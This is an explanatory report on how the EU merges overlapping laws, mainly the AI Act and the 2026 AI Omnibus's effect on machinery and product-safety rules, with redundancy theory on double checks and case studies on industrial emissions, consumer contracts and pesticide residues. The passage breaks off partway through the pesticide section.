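# Merging overlapping technology laws in the EU and its effect on AI safety protections

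## The AI Act, the laws it overlaps with, and how the EU merges laws

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Many of the firms that make or use AI must also follow older EU laws on product safety, personal data, cybersecurity and online platforms. Two laws overlap when both put duties on the same firm for the same product, risk or event. Since 2025 the EU has been reviewing, merging and trimming its digital laws, and in July 2026 it amended the AI Act, partly to remove overlap with product-safety law. Supporters and critics disagree about whether this programme leaves the public with less protection.

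### The layers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses and has separate rules for the general-purpose models that many systems run on.

The AI Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, added this ban in July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

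High-risk systems rank below the banned ones. They are lawful but carry the fullest set of duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. AI covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law requires a third-party check before sale.

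Whether an AI system meets the first condition depends on both its purpose and what happens if it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or fill the room with carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold room or a higher bill.

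Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator for network industries, and CMS's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by a law firm, set out several of them. In plain words, the provider must:

- manage risk, by finding and reducing dangers over the system's whole life and reviewing the results regularly;
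- govern its data, by training and testing on data that is relevant and representative, and by looking for bias;
- write technical documentation before sale, from which an authority can judge whether the system complies;
- build in logging, so that the system records events automatically;
- design for human oversight, so that a person can follow what the system does and step in;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy and protect the system against errors and attacks;
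- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

The duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and until 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The Act also sets lighter transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. The Act places almost no duties on most other AI systems.

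The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which include the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for these models depend on what a model can do, whereas the rules for AI systems depend on risk. The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable ones, called models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these rules.

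### One camera and the laws that reach it

Suppose a factory mounts an AI camera above a robot, and the software slows or stops the robot when it detects a person nearby. The European Commission uses a nearly identical case as its example of a safety component in machinery.

Machinery law is the oldest of the laws that cover the camera. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It lists protective devices that detect people among the products that need a stricter check before sale. The maker may do this check itself only if it follows official technical standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and it may not do so if the camera's behaviour keeps evolving through machine learning. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, includes such components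 among the six categories for which an outside check is compulsory.

Much of what the AI Act requires has a counterpart in the Machinery Regulation, though the match is uneven:

| Duty under the AI Act | Nearest duty under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Risk management over the system's whole life | Risk assessment covering foreseeable misuse and any planned self-evolution of the machine |
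| Quality of training and test data | No equivalent among the essential safety requirements |
| Technical documentation | Technical documentation, kept for at least ten years |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | For self-evolving systems, records of safety decisions, kept for one year; a log of interventions and safety-software versions, kept for five |
| Human oversight | Stop controls; for self-evolving systems, the possibility of correction at all times |
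| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Control systems that withstand faults and foreseeable attacks; protection of safety software against corruption |
| Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | Sample tests and a complaints register where the risk calls for them; a report when a non-compliant machine is dangerous |

The machinery law has stricter record-keeping requirements than the AI Act but weaker data requirements. Its purpose is also narrower, because it protects health, safety, property and in some cases the environment, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. If the camera recognised wheelchair users less reliably than people on foot, this would be a hazard under the machinery law, and the maker should have found it in its risk assessment. Under the AI Act's own rules it would also be a fault in the data, of a kind the maker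 would have had to look for during development.

Other laws also apply to the camera. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements, governs its security against hackers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if anyone can identify the workers from its images. National rules on safety at work govern how the factory uses the camera. The AI Act's high-risk duties now apply to it only indirectly, through the product law, because the AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where those duties apply directly, to Section B.

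### Three things that "overlap" can mean

The camera's maker may have to protect its software against tampering under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirement. Anyone removing a duplicate requirement has to judge whether the remaining one is at least as strict. Legislators have already made that judgement for one pair of laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

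The extent of this duplication is less clear than the political debate suggests. In one explanatory paragraph of the AI Omnibus, the European Union describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". Five paragraphs later, it justifies moving machinery by saying that the two regulations "might lead to overlaps". Both statements can be true if the requirements differ but the tests and files used to prove compliance overlap.

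Duplicate paperwork is the easier problem. A public body that uses a high-risk system on personal data may have to complete both a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act, which partly overlap. Since July 2026, it may copy or cite the relevant parts of one in the other. Article 8(2) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, similarly lets makers of products under Section A include the AI tests and documents in the product file they already keep. A cyberattack on a bank can also trigger separate reports under several laws. *Digital Package*, the European Commission's explanation of the reforms it proposed in November 2025, describes a single entry point for filing them and says this would change neither the reporting duties nor the authorities that receive the reports. If that holds, firms would save time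 without any loss to the public.

The last situation is when two authorities have power over the same matter. When a very large online platform builds AI into its service, the Commission supervises the platform under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while a national authority could have supervised the AI inside it. The AI Omnibus gives this AI supervision to the AI Office alone. The platform's duties under the AI Act stay the same, but different officials, with a different budget and different priorities, now decide whether to open a case. Two authorities can also look at one product without duplicating each other's work. For a robot with a camera, a machinery inspector checks whether the camera stops the robot, and a data protection authority checks who keeps the footage.

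### How the EU makes, changes and merges its laws

In nearly all fields, only the Commission may propose an EU law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text. Their negotiators usually settle the text with the Commission in closed meetings before the final votes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council fixed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. They reached an informal deal in December 2023, and the final votes followed in March and May 2024. Changing the law takes the same steps, though the AI Omnibus completed them in about eight months.

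The merged law is normally a regulation or a directive. A regulation binds firms directly in every member state, while a directive sets a goal and each state writes national law to reach it.

Much of a law's detail is added later, by bodies other than Parliament and the Council. A law can empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement the law or amend its less essential parts. Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. They have three months to veto it under the AI Act and two under the Machinery Regulation, and either period can be extended once by the same length. This matters for the camera because the AI requirements for machinery will come in a delegated act, due to apply by 2 August 2028, so the Commission will write them and Parliament and the Council can only accept or veto them.

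Below that level are harmonised standards, technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, cites a standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Standards therefore determine much of what "suitable accuracy" or "adequate logging" means in practice, but they have been slow to arrive. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and instead pointed firms to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of compliance. Products that need an outside check go to a notified body, an independent organisation with official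 authority to test products against EU law.

Consolidation means replacing overlapping laws, procedures or supervisors with fewer. Legislators can combine the texts, as in the Commission's November 2025 plan to merge five EU data laws into two. They can also keep both texts and let one apply in place of the other, as the AI Omnibus does for machinery.

The EU often uses fitness checks and omnibuses in this work. In a fitness check, the Commission evaluates a group of related laws together. It examines whether they work, what they cost, whether they are still needed, whether they fit together, and what the EU adds that member states could not do alone. A fitness check doesn't change any law itself, but the Commission often uses one to prepare a proposal. In November 2025, it opened a consultation for a fitness check of digital law. An omnibus is a single act that amends several laws. The AI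 Omnibus amends the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the EU's main aviation safety law.

How a merger affects national rules depends on the type of harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation, which EU directives on safety at work use, lets member states keep or adopt stricter rules than the EU's, while full harmonisation does not. Both types can affect the same machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, member states may not block the sale of a compliant machine for reasons the Regulation covers, but they may set their own rules to protect the workers who use it, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

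### What the two camps dispute

The European Commission says its package will remove overlapping and outdated provisions while keeping citizens' rights intact, and the preamble to the AI Omnibus includes the same promise for health, safety and fundamental rights. Digital-rights groups and others who oppose parts of the programme mostly accept that filling in the same form twice protects nobody. They object that rules which look alike rarely have the same scope, so simplification can remove protections that only the discarded rule provided. The preamble cannot settle this dispute, because it records what the legislators intended, while the disagreement is about the effect of the remaining rule once the other is gone.

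That calls for a definition of protection that does not depend on which camp is speaking. The level of protection, in the sense used from here on, is what a rule delivers on five counts:

- Coverage: which firms, products and people the rule reaches. Whether the gas appliance's software is a safety component is a question of coverage.
- Requirement: what a firm must do. The AI Act's duty to examine training data, which the Machinery Regulation lacks so far, belongs here.
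- Timing: the date from which the duty binds. For AI in Annex I products this is August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided.
- Checking: who verifies compliance before sale, whether the maker itself or a notified body.
- Enforcement: who acts against a breach, and with what penalty. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the high-risk duties, with lower caps for smaller firms. The Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to each member state.

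A merger can make enforcement stricter while narrowing what the law covers. The Commission's proposal on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor's device, would move the rules on access to that device from an older privacy directive into the GDPR where personal data is involved. A firm that broke them could then be fined up to 4% of its annual turnover, so enforcement would be stricter than it is now. But the proposal also lists harmless uses, such as counting visits, for which a website would no longer need to ask permission. How much this narrowing matters depends on which uses end up on the list.

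## What a second, overlapping rule adds to safety and what it costs

When one rule replaces two, the public stays as safe as before only if the remaining rule stops as many dangerous products as the two did together. Political scientists and engineers have studied this question since at least the 1960s, and their answers depend mostly on whether the two rules catch the same faults or different ones.

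### The case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau began his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is redundant, with more than one way to do the same job. Many administrators held the opposite ideal for government, with one office for each task and no overlap.

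*Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk post on military procurement, quotes and explains a result by the mathematician John von Neumann that Landau relied on. A process of 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time, succeeds only about 37% of the time. Backups make failure less likely. If a part fails one time in ten, two such parts will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand, provided that they fail independently. The post adds that the people running a lone project may not notice their own mistakes. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and it learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX built a rival rocket.

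Landau later turned against efficiency as a goal. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argued that an organisation with no spare capacity can fail when any single part does. For example, Chrysler had eliminated its stock of parts, so a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They wanted managers to look for the failures that could wreck a whole programme and add backups only there, as Boeing did by fitting three inertial navigation systems to the 747. They also saw little sense in making an organisation cheaper before measuring whether it works. The AI Omnibus is open to that criticism, since the high-risk duties it trims do not apply yet and nobody has measured what they catch.

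The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) apply the argument to regulators in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. They imagine an offshore drilling rig whose main regulator has been lax. The Coast Guard, which inspects the rig for its own reasons, may still find a violation. They avoid the word "redundancy" because two authorities with the same task seldom do exactly the same thing. In US competition law, for instance, the Justice Department pursues criminal penalties, while the Federal Trade Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct.

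Overlap may also make regulators harder to manipulate, because an interest group has to spend more to win over two agencies than one (Gersen 2011, *Designing Agencies*). *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that US banks could choose to answer to the weakest regulator because each regulator had exclusive authority over its own institutions. More overlap might have removed that choice, although policymakers blamed overlap for it.

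The most direct evidence that overlap can work comes from the legal scholar Todd Aagaard's study of six cases involving two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In all six, the agencies made their rules reinforce each other and smoothed over mismatches between the underlying statutes. Because these cases are all successes, they provide little evidence of how often agencies manage overlap this well.

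### What the second rule costs

There is also evidence that overlap between the same two agencies has drawbacks. GAO's *Worker Protection* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined how four federal agencies, including OSHA and the EPA, protected workers at plants that handle hazardous materials. The auditors contacted 40 facilities in nine states. Managers described separate agencies investigating the same accident at the same time, requesting the same information and interviewing the same employees. Facilities gave the same workers the same type of training to satisfy both agencies. Managers also believed they had to keep several emergency plans, and feared that in an accident nobody would be sure which plan to follow or whom to notify.

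That confusion could get someone hurt, so overlap can reduce safety as well as cost money. Employers and unions said that, even with overlapping rules, workers who handle reactive chemical mixtures had too little protection. GAO picked most of the facilities because more than one agency had recently inspected or investigated them, so the typical plant probably faced less duplication. The agencies had already agreed to accept a single combined emergency plan, but most managers did not know about it. The remedy for that part of the problem was to merge the paperwork and publicise the change while keeping both sets of rules in force.

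Firms also object to contradictory duties. Two rules that differ only in strictness do not contradict each other, because a firm that meets the stricter one meets both. Legislators can still treat such a difference as a conflict, as in a US dispute over workplace chemicals. Under a draft bill, the EPA could not issue a chemical rule inconsistent with another agency's rule for the same substance. Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* quotes a prediction that the EPA would then have to defer to OSHA's exposure limits, many of which OSHA itself describes as outdated. Real contradictions do occur, as Gersen points out, for example when two agencies interpret the same statutory term differently.

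In China too, contractors' compliance costs in public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not in a straight line, according to Xiong, Wang and colleagues in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*.

Overlap can also lead each regulator to leave the work to the other. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, found that US statutes often give two agencies the same power, usually by accident or as a side effect, and that Congress and the White House push the agencies to avoid using it twice. Freeman and Rossi cite Marisam for the view that abdication is the most common outcome. A second law may therefore not add a second check.

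*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models how people guarding the same system rely on each other. Any one guard can catch an error alone, and all receive the same punishment if nobody does. Each guard weighs the effort of being careful against the chance that the others will miss the error too. That chance falls with every added guard, so everyone takes less care. Adding guards still makes the system more reliable if the effort needed to lower a guard's miss rate by a further small, fixed amount rises by more than 1% for each 1% cut in that rate. If it rises by exactly 1%, every halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort, and adding guards does not change the chance that an error gets through. If it rises by less than 1%, adding guards makes the system less reliable.

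Cheng's guards are identical and share one punishment, which fits colleagues in one inspectorate better than two authorities that answer separately for their own laws. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which agencies can have different aims. In that model, a second agency helps when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's, but free-riding makes things worse when their aims already match. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system to test three reasons why adding guards might reduce security: a common error that defeats them all, reliance on one another, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. The results supported two of the three.

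### Two checks in numbers

Suppose two checks examine the same set of product faults. Check A catches 70% of them and check B catches 60%, so A misses 30% and B misses 40%. If the checks are independent, meaning B is no more or less likely to miss a fault that A missed, together they miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%. A merged check would have to catch 88% to do as well.

If B misses every fault that A misses, the pair misses the same 30% as A alone, so the merged check needs to catch only 70% to match the pair.

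One formula covers both cases. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of faults that the two checks miss, and let *c* be the covariance of their misses, the extent to which the misses coincide more or less often than chance would produce:

- share of faults that both checks miss = *a* × *b* + *c*
- share that a merged check must catch to do as well = 1 − *a* × *b* − *c*

The covariance is zero for independent checks and positive when the same faults tend to get past both. It is negative when each check is strong where the other is weak.

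Software engineers have studied this because they sometimes have two teams write separate versions of one program, hoping the versions won't fail at the same time. In early models, the versions always failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes a later model in which the teams must use different methods, so that what is difficult for one may be easy for the other. In that model, the versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, found that the same two quantities determine the value of combining techniques for finding faults, namely how good each technique is and how much the techniques depend on each other.

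The effect is large even when the checks differ modestly. Suppose half the faults are mechanical and half come from poor training data. Check A misses 10% of the mechanical faults and 50% of the data faults, while check B misses 20% and 60%. Both are weak on data, and together they miss 16% of all faults. If B instead misses 60% of the mechanical faults and 20% of the data faults, the pair misses only 8%, although B alone still misses 40% of all faults.

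| How the misses relate | Covariance | Pair misses | Merged check must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks never miss the same fault | −0.12 | 0% | 100% |
| Each is stronger where the other is weaker | −0.04 | 8% | 92% |
| Independent | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Both are weak on the same kind of fault | +0.04 | 16% | 84% |
| B misses everything that A misses | +0.18 | 30% | 70% |

These figures assume that running two checks does not make either of them worse. If double paperwork takes so much staff time that each check catches ten percentage points fewer faults, A falls to 60% and B to 50%. If the checks are independent, they then miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of faults together, so the merged check needs to catch 80% to match them. If each loses twenty points, the pair misses 30%, the same as A alone without the extra paperwork. If B misses everything that A misses, any drop in A's catch rate makes the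 pair worse than A alone.

The calculation treats all faults as equally serious, but some do more harm than others. A merger that lets through a few more faulty labels but no more faulty brakes may be acceptable. Engineers have also found it hard to estimate how much a second check adds, even in software, where they can run thousands of tests. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that using two versions of a program is more reliable than using one, but no agreement on how much more.

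### When merging costs safety and when it adds to it

A merger is likely to reduce safety when the two rules catch different faults and the merged rule drops requirements that only one of them had. Evidence of this risk would be faults that were found under one rule but missed under the other. If such faults were common before a merger, the merged rule has to include the tests that found them.

A merger is likely to improve safety when checks under the two rules find the same faults or when qualified staff are scarce. Signs of scarcity include long queues for approval, inspectors covering too many sites, and firms assigning the same few engineers to both files. Safety improves only if the people freed from paperwork go back to testing. If the firm or the authority uses the freed time to cut spending instead, the merged check is no better than the stronger of the old ones.

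A merger can also keep both sets of requirements and assign them to a single checker. This may preserve most of the protection, because a checker who runs both sets of tests can find both kinds of fault. But it removes the chance that someone else will notice the checker's mistakes.

Two rules being equally strict is therefore not enough to justify dropping one. If two independent checks each catch 70% of faults, together they miss 9%, while either one alone misses 30%. As a safeguard, the AI Omnibus lets the Commission limit an AI Act duty only if a product law protects equally well and the overall level of protection under the AI Act stays intact.

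### Does the AI Act catch different faults?

Recital 37, an explanatory paragraph in the AI Omnibus, presents the AI Act as a complement to product law. It lists the risks that the Act's high-risk requirements address, which it treats as specific to AI: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. If product law does not cover these risks, the two sets of rules mostly address different faults, and dropping the AI requirements would reduce safety.

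With the camera above the factory robot, the Machinery Regulation covers a stop mechanism that jams, while both it and the AI Act cover a hacker who disables the software. Both also cover the camera's trouble with wheelchair users, but only the AI Act requires the maker to examine the training data. Under recital 42, the planned delegated act for machinery must copy the relevant AI requirements into the machinery law, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. On paper, this keeps both sets of requirements.

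The AI Act never required a second, independent inspection for most products under Section A. These products go through the assessment procedure in their own product law, and where that law lets the maker rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the AI Omnibus confirms that this remains possible. Before sale, the AI Act mainly adds requirements for whoever already does the assessment to check, so the safety value of the merger depends on whether those requirements are kept when they are copied into product law.

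Device manufacturers dispute that a separate procedure would find anything new. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written for the trade body MedTech Europe, Olbrechts (2026) gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety over the product's life, so a separate AI pathway would duplicate the process "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". Olbrechts wants to keep the AI requirements but have the existing device assessors apply them.

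This assumes that the covariance is high, meaning that the two rules tend to catch and miss the same faults. That may be true of many faults, but the case is weaker for bias. Suppose the software is 95% accurate for 90% of patients and 70% accurate for the other 10%, who belong to a group that is rare in the training data. Its average accuracy is 92.5%, and a clinical study that reports only the average could pass it. Either a duty to examine the training data or a device rule that required results for each group would make the maker look for the gap.

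Olbrechts also acknowledges that some notified bodies lack the specialist skills to assess AI. This shortage favours a single assessment, since two procedures would compete for the same few experts. It is also a risk whichever law requires the assessment, because an assessor who cannot judge training data will miss most problems with it.

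## Where the merged standard is set: factories, consumer contracts and pesticide residues

Merging rules means deciding how strict the new rule will be. If one country allows 0.5 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of apples and another allows 1 milligram, a single EU limit cannot match both. Choosing 0.5 is called levelling up, because people in the laxer country gain protection and nobody loses any. A limit of 1 milligram would level down, reducing protection in the stricter country without increasing it anywhere else. Many mergers do both, since they set hundreds of standards at once.

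Whether merging laws strengthens or weakens protections plausibly depends on whether member states may keep stricter rules of their own, and on whether lawmakers merge the old laws to repair a failure or to cut costs. Three mergers from 2008 to 2011, on factories, consumer contracts and pesticides, allow a rough test of this hypothesis.

### Factories: binding emission ranges

The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 merged seven directives. The broadest of them already required large industrial sites to hold a pollution permit. The others covered combustion plants, waste incinerators, sites that use solvents, and makers of the white pigment titanium dioxide, according to *Industrial emissions* (2022), a summary by the environmental policy institute IEEP. In its impact assessment for the merger, the European Commission complained that many permits fell short of what good technology could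 achieve and that the complicated set of directives created needless paperwork.

Both the old permit law and the new one rely on "best available techniques", the most effective methods of preventing pollution that plants in a sector can afford. The 2010 directive made them binding in four steps:

1. Officials, industry and environmental groups collect data on how real plants perform and write a reference document for the sector.
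2. The Commission adopts the core of that document as a legal decision, after a vote by a committee of member states. The decision gives a range of emissions that plants using the best available techniques achieve.
3. The authority that issues a plant's permit sets limits that keep its emissions, in normal operation, from exceeding that range.
4. Within four years of the decision, the authority updates existing permits and the plants comply.

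Suppose the range for a pollutant is 10 to 130 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. Under the old permit law, an authority had to take the reference document into account but could allow 200 if no other law set a lower limit. Under the 2010 directive, emissions may not exceed 130. The authority may express the limit over a different averaging period, but it must then confirm from the monitoring results, at least once a year, that the plant stayed within the range. It may also set a limit below the range, and must set stricter conditions where air-quality law requires them.

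The directive lets an authority set a laxer limit if the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost of reaching the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The authority must give its reasons in the permit, and the limit cannot be laxer than the minimum standards that the directive itself sets for plants such as incinerators. Old power stations also got extra time. Some could follow a national transition plan until mid-2020, and others could run for up to 17,500 more hours before the end of 2023 if their owners then closed them.

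| Count | The seven older directives | The 2010 directive | The 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large industrial sites, plus special rules for some plants | The same sites and a few new activities, such as making wood-based panels | Also more pig and poultry farms, battery factories and some metal mines |
| Requirement | Authorities take the reference documents into account | Emissions may not exceed the range, apart from the exceptions | Authorities set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve within the range |
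| Timing | Various dates, such as October 2007 for existing sites under the permit law | 2013 for new plants, 2014 for most existing ones | National law due by July 2026, with longer transitions for existing plants |
| Checking | No common frequency for inspections | A site visit every one to three years, depending on risk | Also outside audits of each site's environmental management system |
| Enforcement | Each state sets the penalties | Each state sets the penalties | For a company's gravest breaches, a maximum fine of at least 3% of EU turnover |

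The 2010 merger kept or raised every standard, though it did not go as far as the Commission had wanted. The Commission had proposed covering combustion plants from 20 megawatts, but the final law kept the old threshold of 50.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020) concluded that the directive had cut emissions to air substantially and emissions to water by less. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the merger, because the older directives were already reducing emissions and coal plants were closing for other reasons. The evaluation also came too early to measure the effect of the first binding emission ranges for large power plants, which are among the biggest polluters and had until August 2021 to comply.

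The European Commission (2022) put the number of installations under the directive at about 52,000 and reported that governments, industry and civil society all endorsed the permit system. But it thought the directive less effective than it could have been, partly because most authorities had set limits at the lenient end of the range, which in the example means 130 even for a plant that could manage 60. Exceptions were another weak point. In *Impact of Shortlisted Measures*, the Commission considered limiting how long they could last and making every authority weigh costs against benefits by the same method. The 2024 revision includes a common method and requires authorities to reassess exceptions every four years. It also widened the definition of the "best" techniques, which now mentions human health and climate protection (EUR-Lex, 2024).

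In December 2025, less than seven months before the deadline for putting the revision into national law, the Commission proposed to trim it. The Commission's *Environmental omnibus package* (2025) estimates savings of 170 million euros a year on industrial emissions, with "no significant environmental impact overall". That averages about 3,300 euros a year for each of the 52,000 installations. The revision requires each site to have an environmental management system, a written set of goals, procedures and checks. The proposal would let a firm write one system for all its sites in a member state. It would also simplify firms' plans for becoming cleaner, and Cater, Gros and Weizman (2025) report in *EU unveils another plan to roll back environmental rules* that it would cut back emissions reporting.

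The European Commission calls these amendments "limited and targeted". *Environmental Omnibus*, by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, lists the revised directive among the laws that the package would weaken. Both descriptions could be accurate. The changes concern planning and reporting, while most emission cuts come from the binding ranges. But a single system for a refinery and a paint factory would lower protection if it left out a hazard that only one of them has, and less reporting would make the omission harder for outsiders to notice.

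### Consumer contracts: a merger that lost half its contents

The Commission began reviewing EU consumer law in 2004 to simplify and complete it. According to the European Parliament's *Consumer rights* (2008), a summary of the resulting proposal, the aim was to raise consumers' confidence and make firms less reluctant to sell across borders. The proposal would have merged four directives, on doorstep selling, distance selling, unfair contract terms, and the sale of goods and guarantees. All four set only minimum standards, while the merged law would have imposed full harmonisation, overriding stricter national rules.

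The proposal would have removed one of British buyers' best-known rights, the right to reject, which let a shopper return a faulty kettle and demand a refund. The seller could have repaired or replaced the kettle first. Out-Law News' *Commission surrenders on full consumer law harmonisation*, from a law firm's news service, explains that the right would have disappeared simply because the directive did not contain it. The French guarantee against hidden defects was also in doubt.

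The Sales Law Review Group, an Irish expert group, objected in its *Position paper on the proposal for a directive* (2009) that Ireland too would lose its main remedy for faulty goods. It doubted that this loss would help trade. A shopper's contract is with the local retailer, so a producer who exports to other EU countries faces many obstacles before differences in consumer law matter. The group found the case for full harmonisation weakest for goods sold in shops, where the proposal would have changed Irish law the most.

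The proposal met opposition. In July 2009 a committee of the British House of Lords urged the Commission to vary the degree of harmonisation by subject, according to *EU Consumer Rights Directive* (2009), a report in the barristers' magazine Counsel. Viviane Reding, who took over the file as commissioner in 2010, acknowledged that member states, consumer organisations and members of Parliament feared that protection would decline. In March 2010 she announced a move to "targeted harmonisation", which *New consumer rights directive kicked into touch*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, treats as a retreat under criticism. Out-Law News attributes the retreat to the need for votes in Parliament, where the proposal had stalled. In March 2011 members voted for a mixture of minimum and full harmonisation, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer rights* (2011).

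The final directive replaced only the laws on doorstep and distance selling. The other two stayed in force almost unchanged.

| Right | Older directives | 2008 proposal | 2011 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a distance or doorstep purchase | At least 7 days (working days for distance sales); states may give longer | 14 days everywhere | 14 days everywhere |
| Postage for returned goods | Sellers may charge the buyer; states may forbid this | Buyer pays unless the seller agrees to | Buyer pays unless the seller agrees to |
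| Refund for faulty goods | Repair or replacement first; states may allow an immediate refund | Repair or replacement first everywhere | As in the older directive |
| Unfair contract terms | A minimum; states may ban more terms | EU lists that states could not extend | As in the older directive |

Where full harmonisation survived, some consumers gained and others lost. Buyers in countries with a seven-day cancellation period got 14 days instead. German buyers lost a rule that had generally made online sellers pay for returns of goods costing more than 40 euros. According to InternetRetailing's *Controversial consumer right fails to pass European scrutiny*, Members of the European Parliament tried to write a similar rule into the directive but did not win the governments' support.

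The new law also changed how long buyers have to cancel when the seller never tells them they can. In distance selling, the right used to expire after about three months. In doorstep selling, the EU's top court had ruled in 2001 that states could not end the right after a year if the buyer had received no notice. The new law ends it twelve months after the normal cancellation period in both cases, which gave online shoppers more protection and doorstep buyers less.

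Coverage, timing and enforcement changed less. The directive took effect in June 2014 and added some basic information duties for shops, and states may add to those duties. Consumer contracts undergo no check before sale, so the merger had no such check to change. States kept control of penalties until a 2019 amendment, which covers widespread breaches that national authorities pursue together and requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

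The EU replaced the sales directive separately in 2019. This time it chose full harmonisation, but it let member states keep a right to an immediate refund for defects that appear within 30 days of delivery. The exception protects a version of the British and Irish rule that the 2008 proposal would have abolished.

### Pesticide residues: the highest national limit as a starting point

Regulation 396/2005 sets the maximum amount of each pesticide that may remain on each food sold in the EU. Before its limits took effect on 1 September 2008, the EU had common limits for about 250 substances, and national limits applied to the rest. In *New rules on pesticide residues to strengthen food safety in the* (2008), the European Commission promised food safety for all consumers and an end to traders' confusion over 27 national lists, so the merger was meant to improve safety and reduce costs.

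To set a residue limit, regulators estimate how much of a pesticide remains on a crop when farmers use it properly, check that this amount is safe to eat, and set the limit slightly higher. Food above the limit is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Because pests and weather differ, an Italian grower may need more of a fungicide than a German one, and a common limit at the German level could make the Italian's apples illegal even if they were safe. This gave the Commission a reason to start from the highest national limit for each pesticide and food, and it generally did so. Greenpeace and the Austrian group Global 2000 commissioned a report on the limits, Neumeister's *Die unsicheren Pestizidhöchstmengen in der EU* (2008), and object in its foreword that starting from the highest limits reversed the regulation's own principle, which calls for the lowest level achievable with good farming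 practice.

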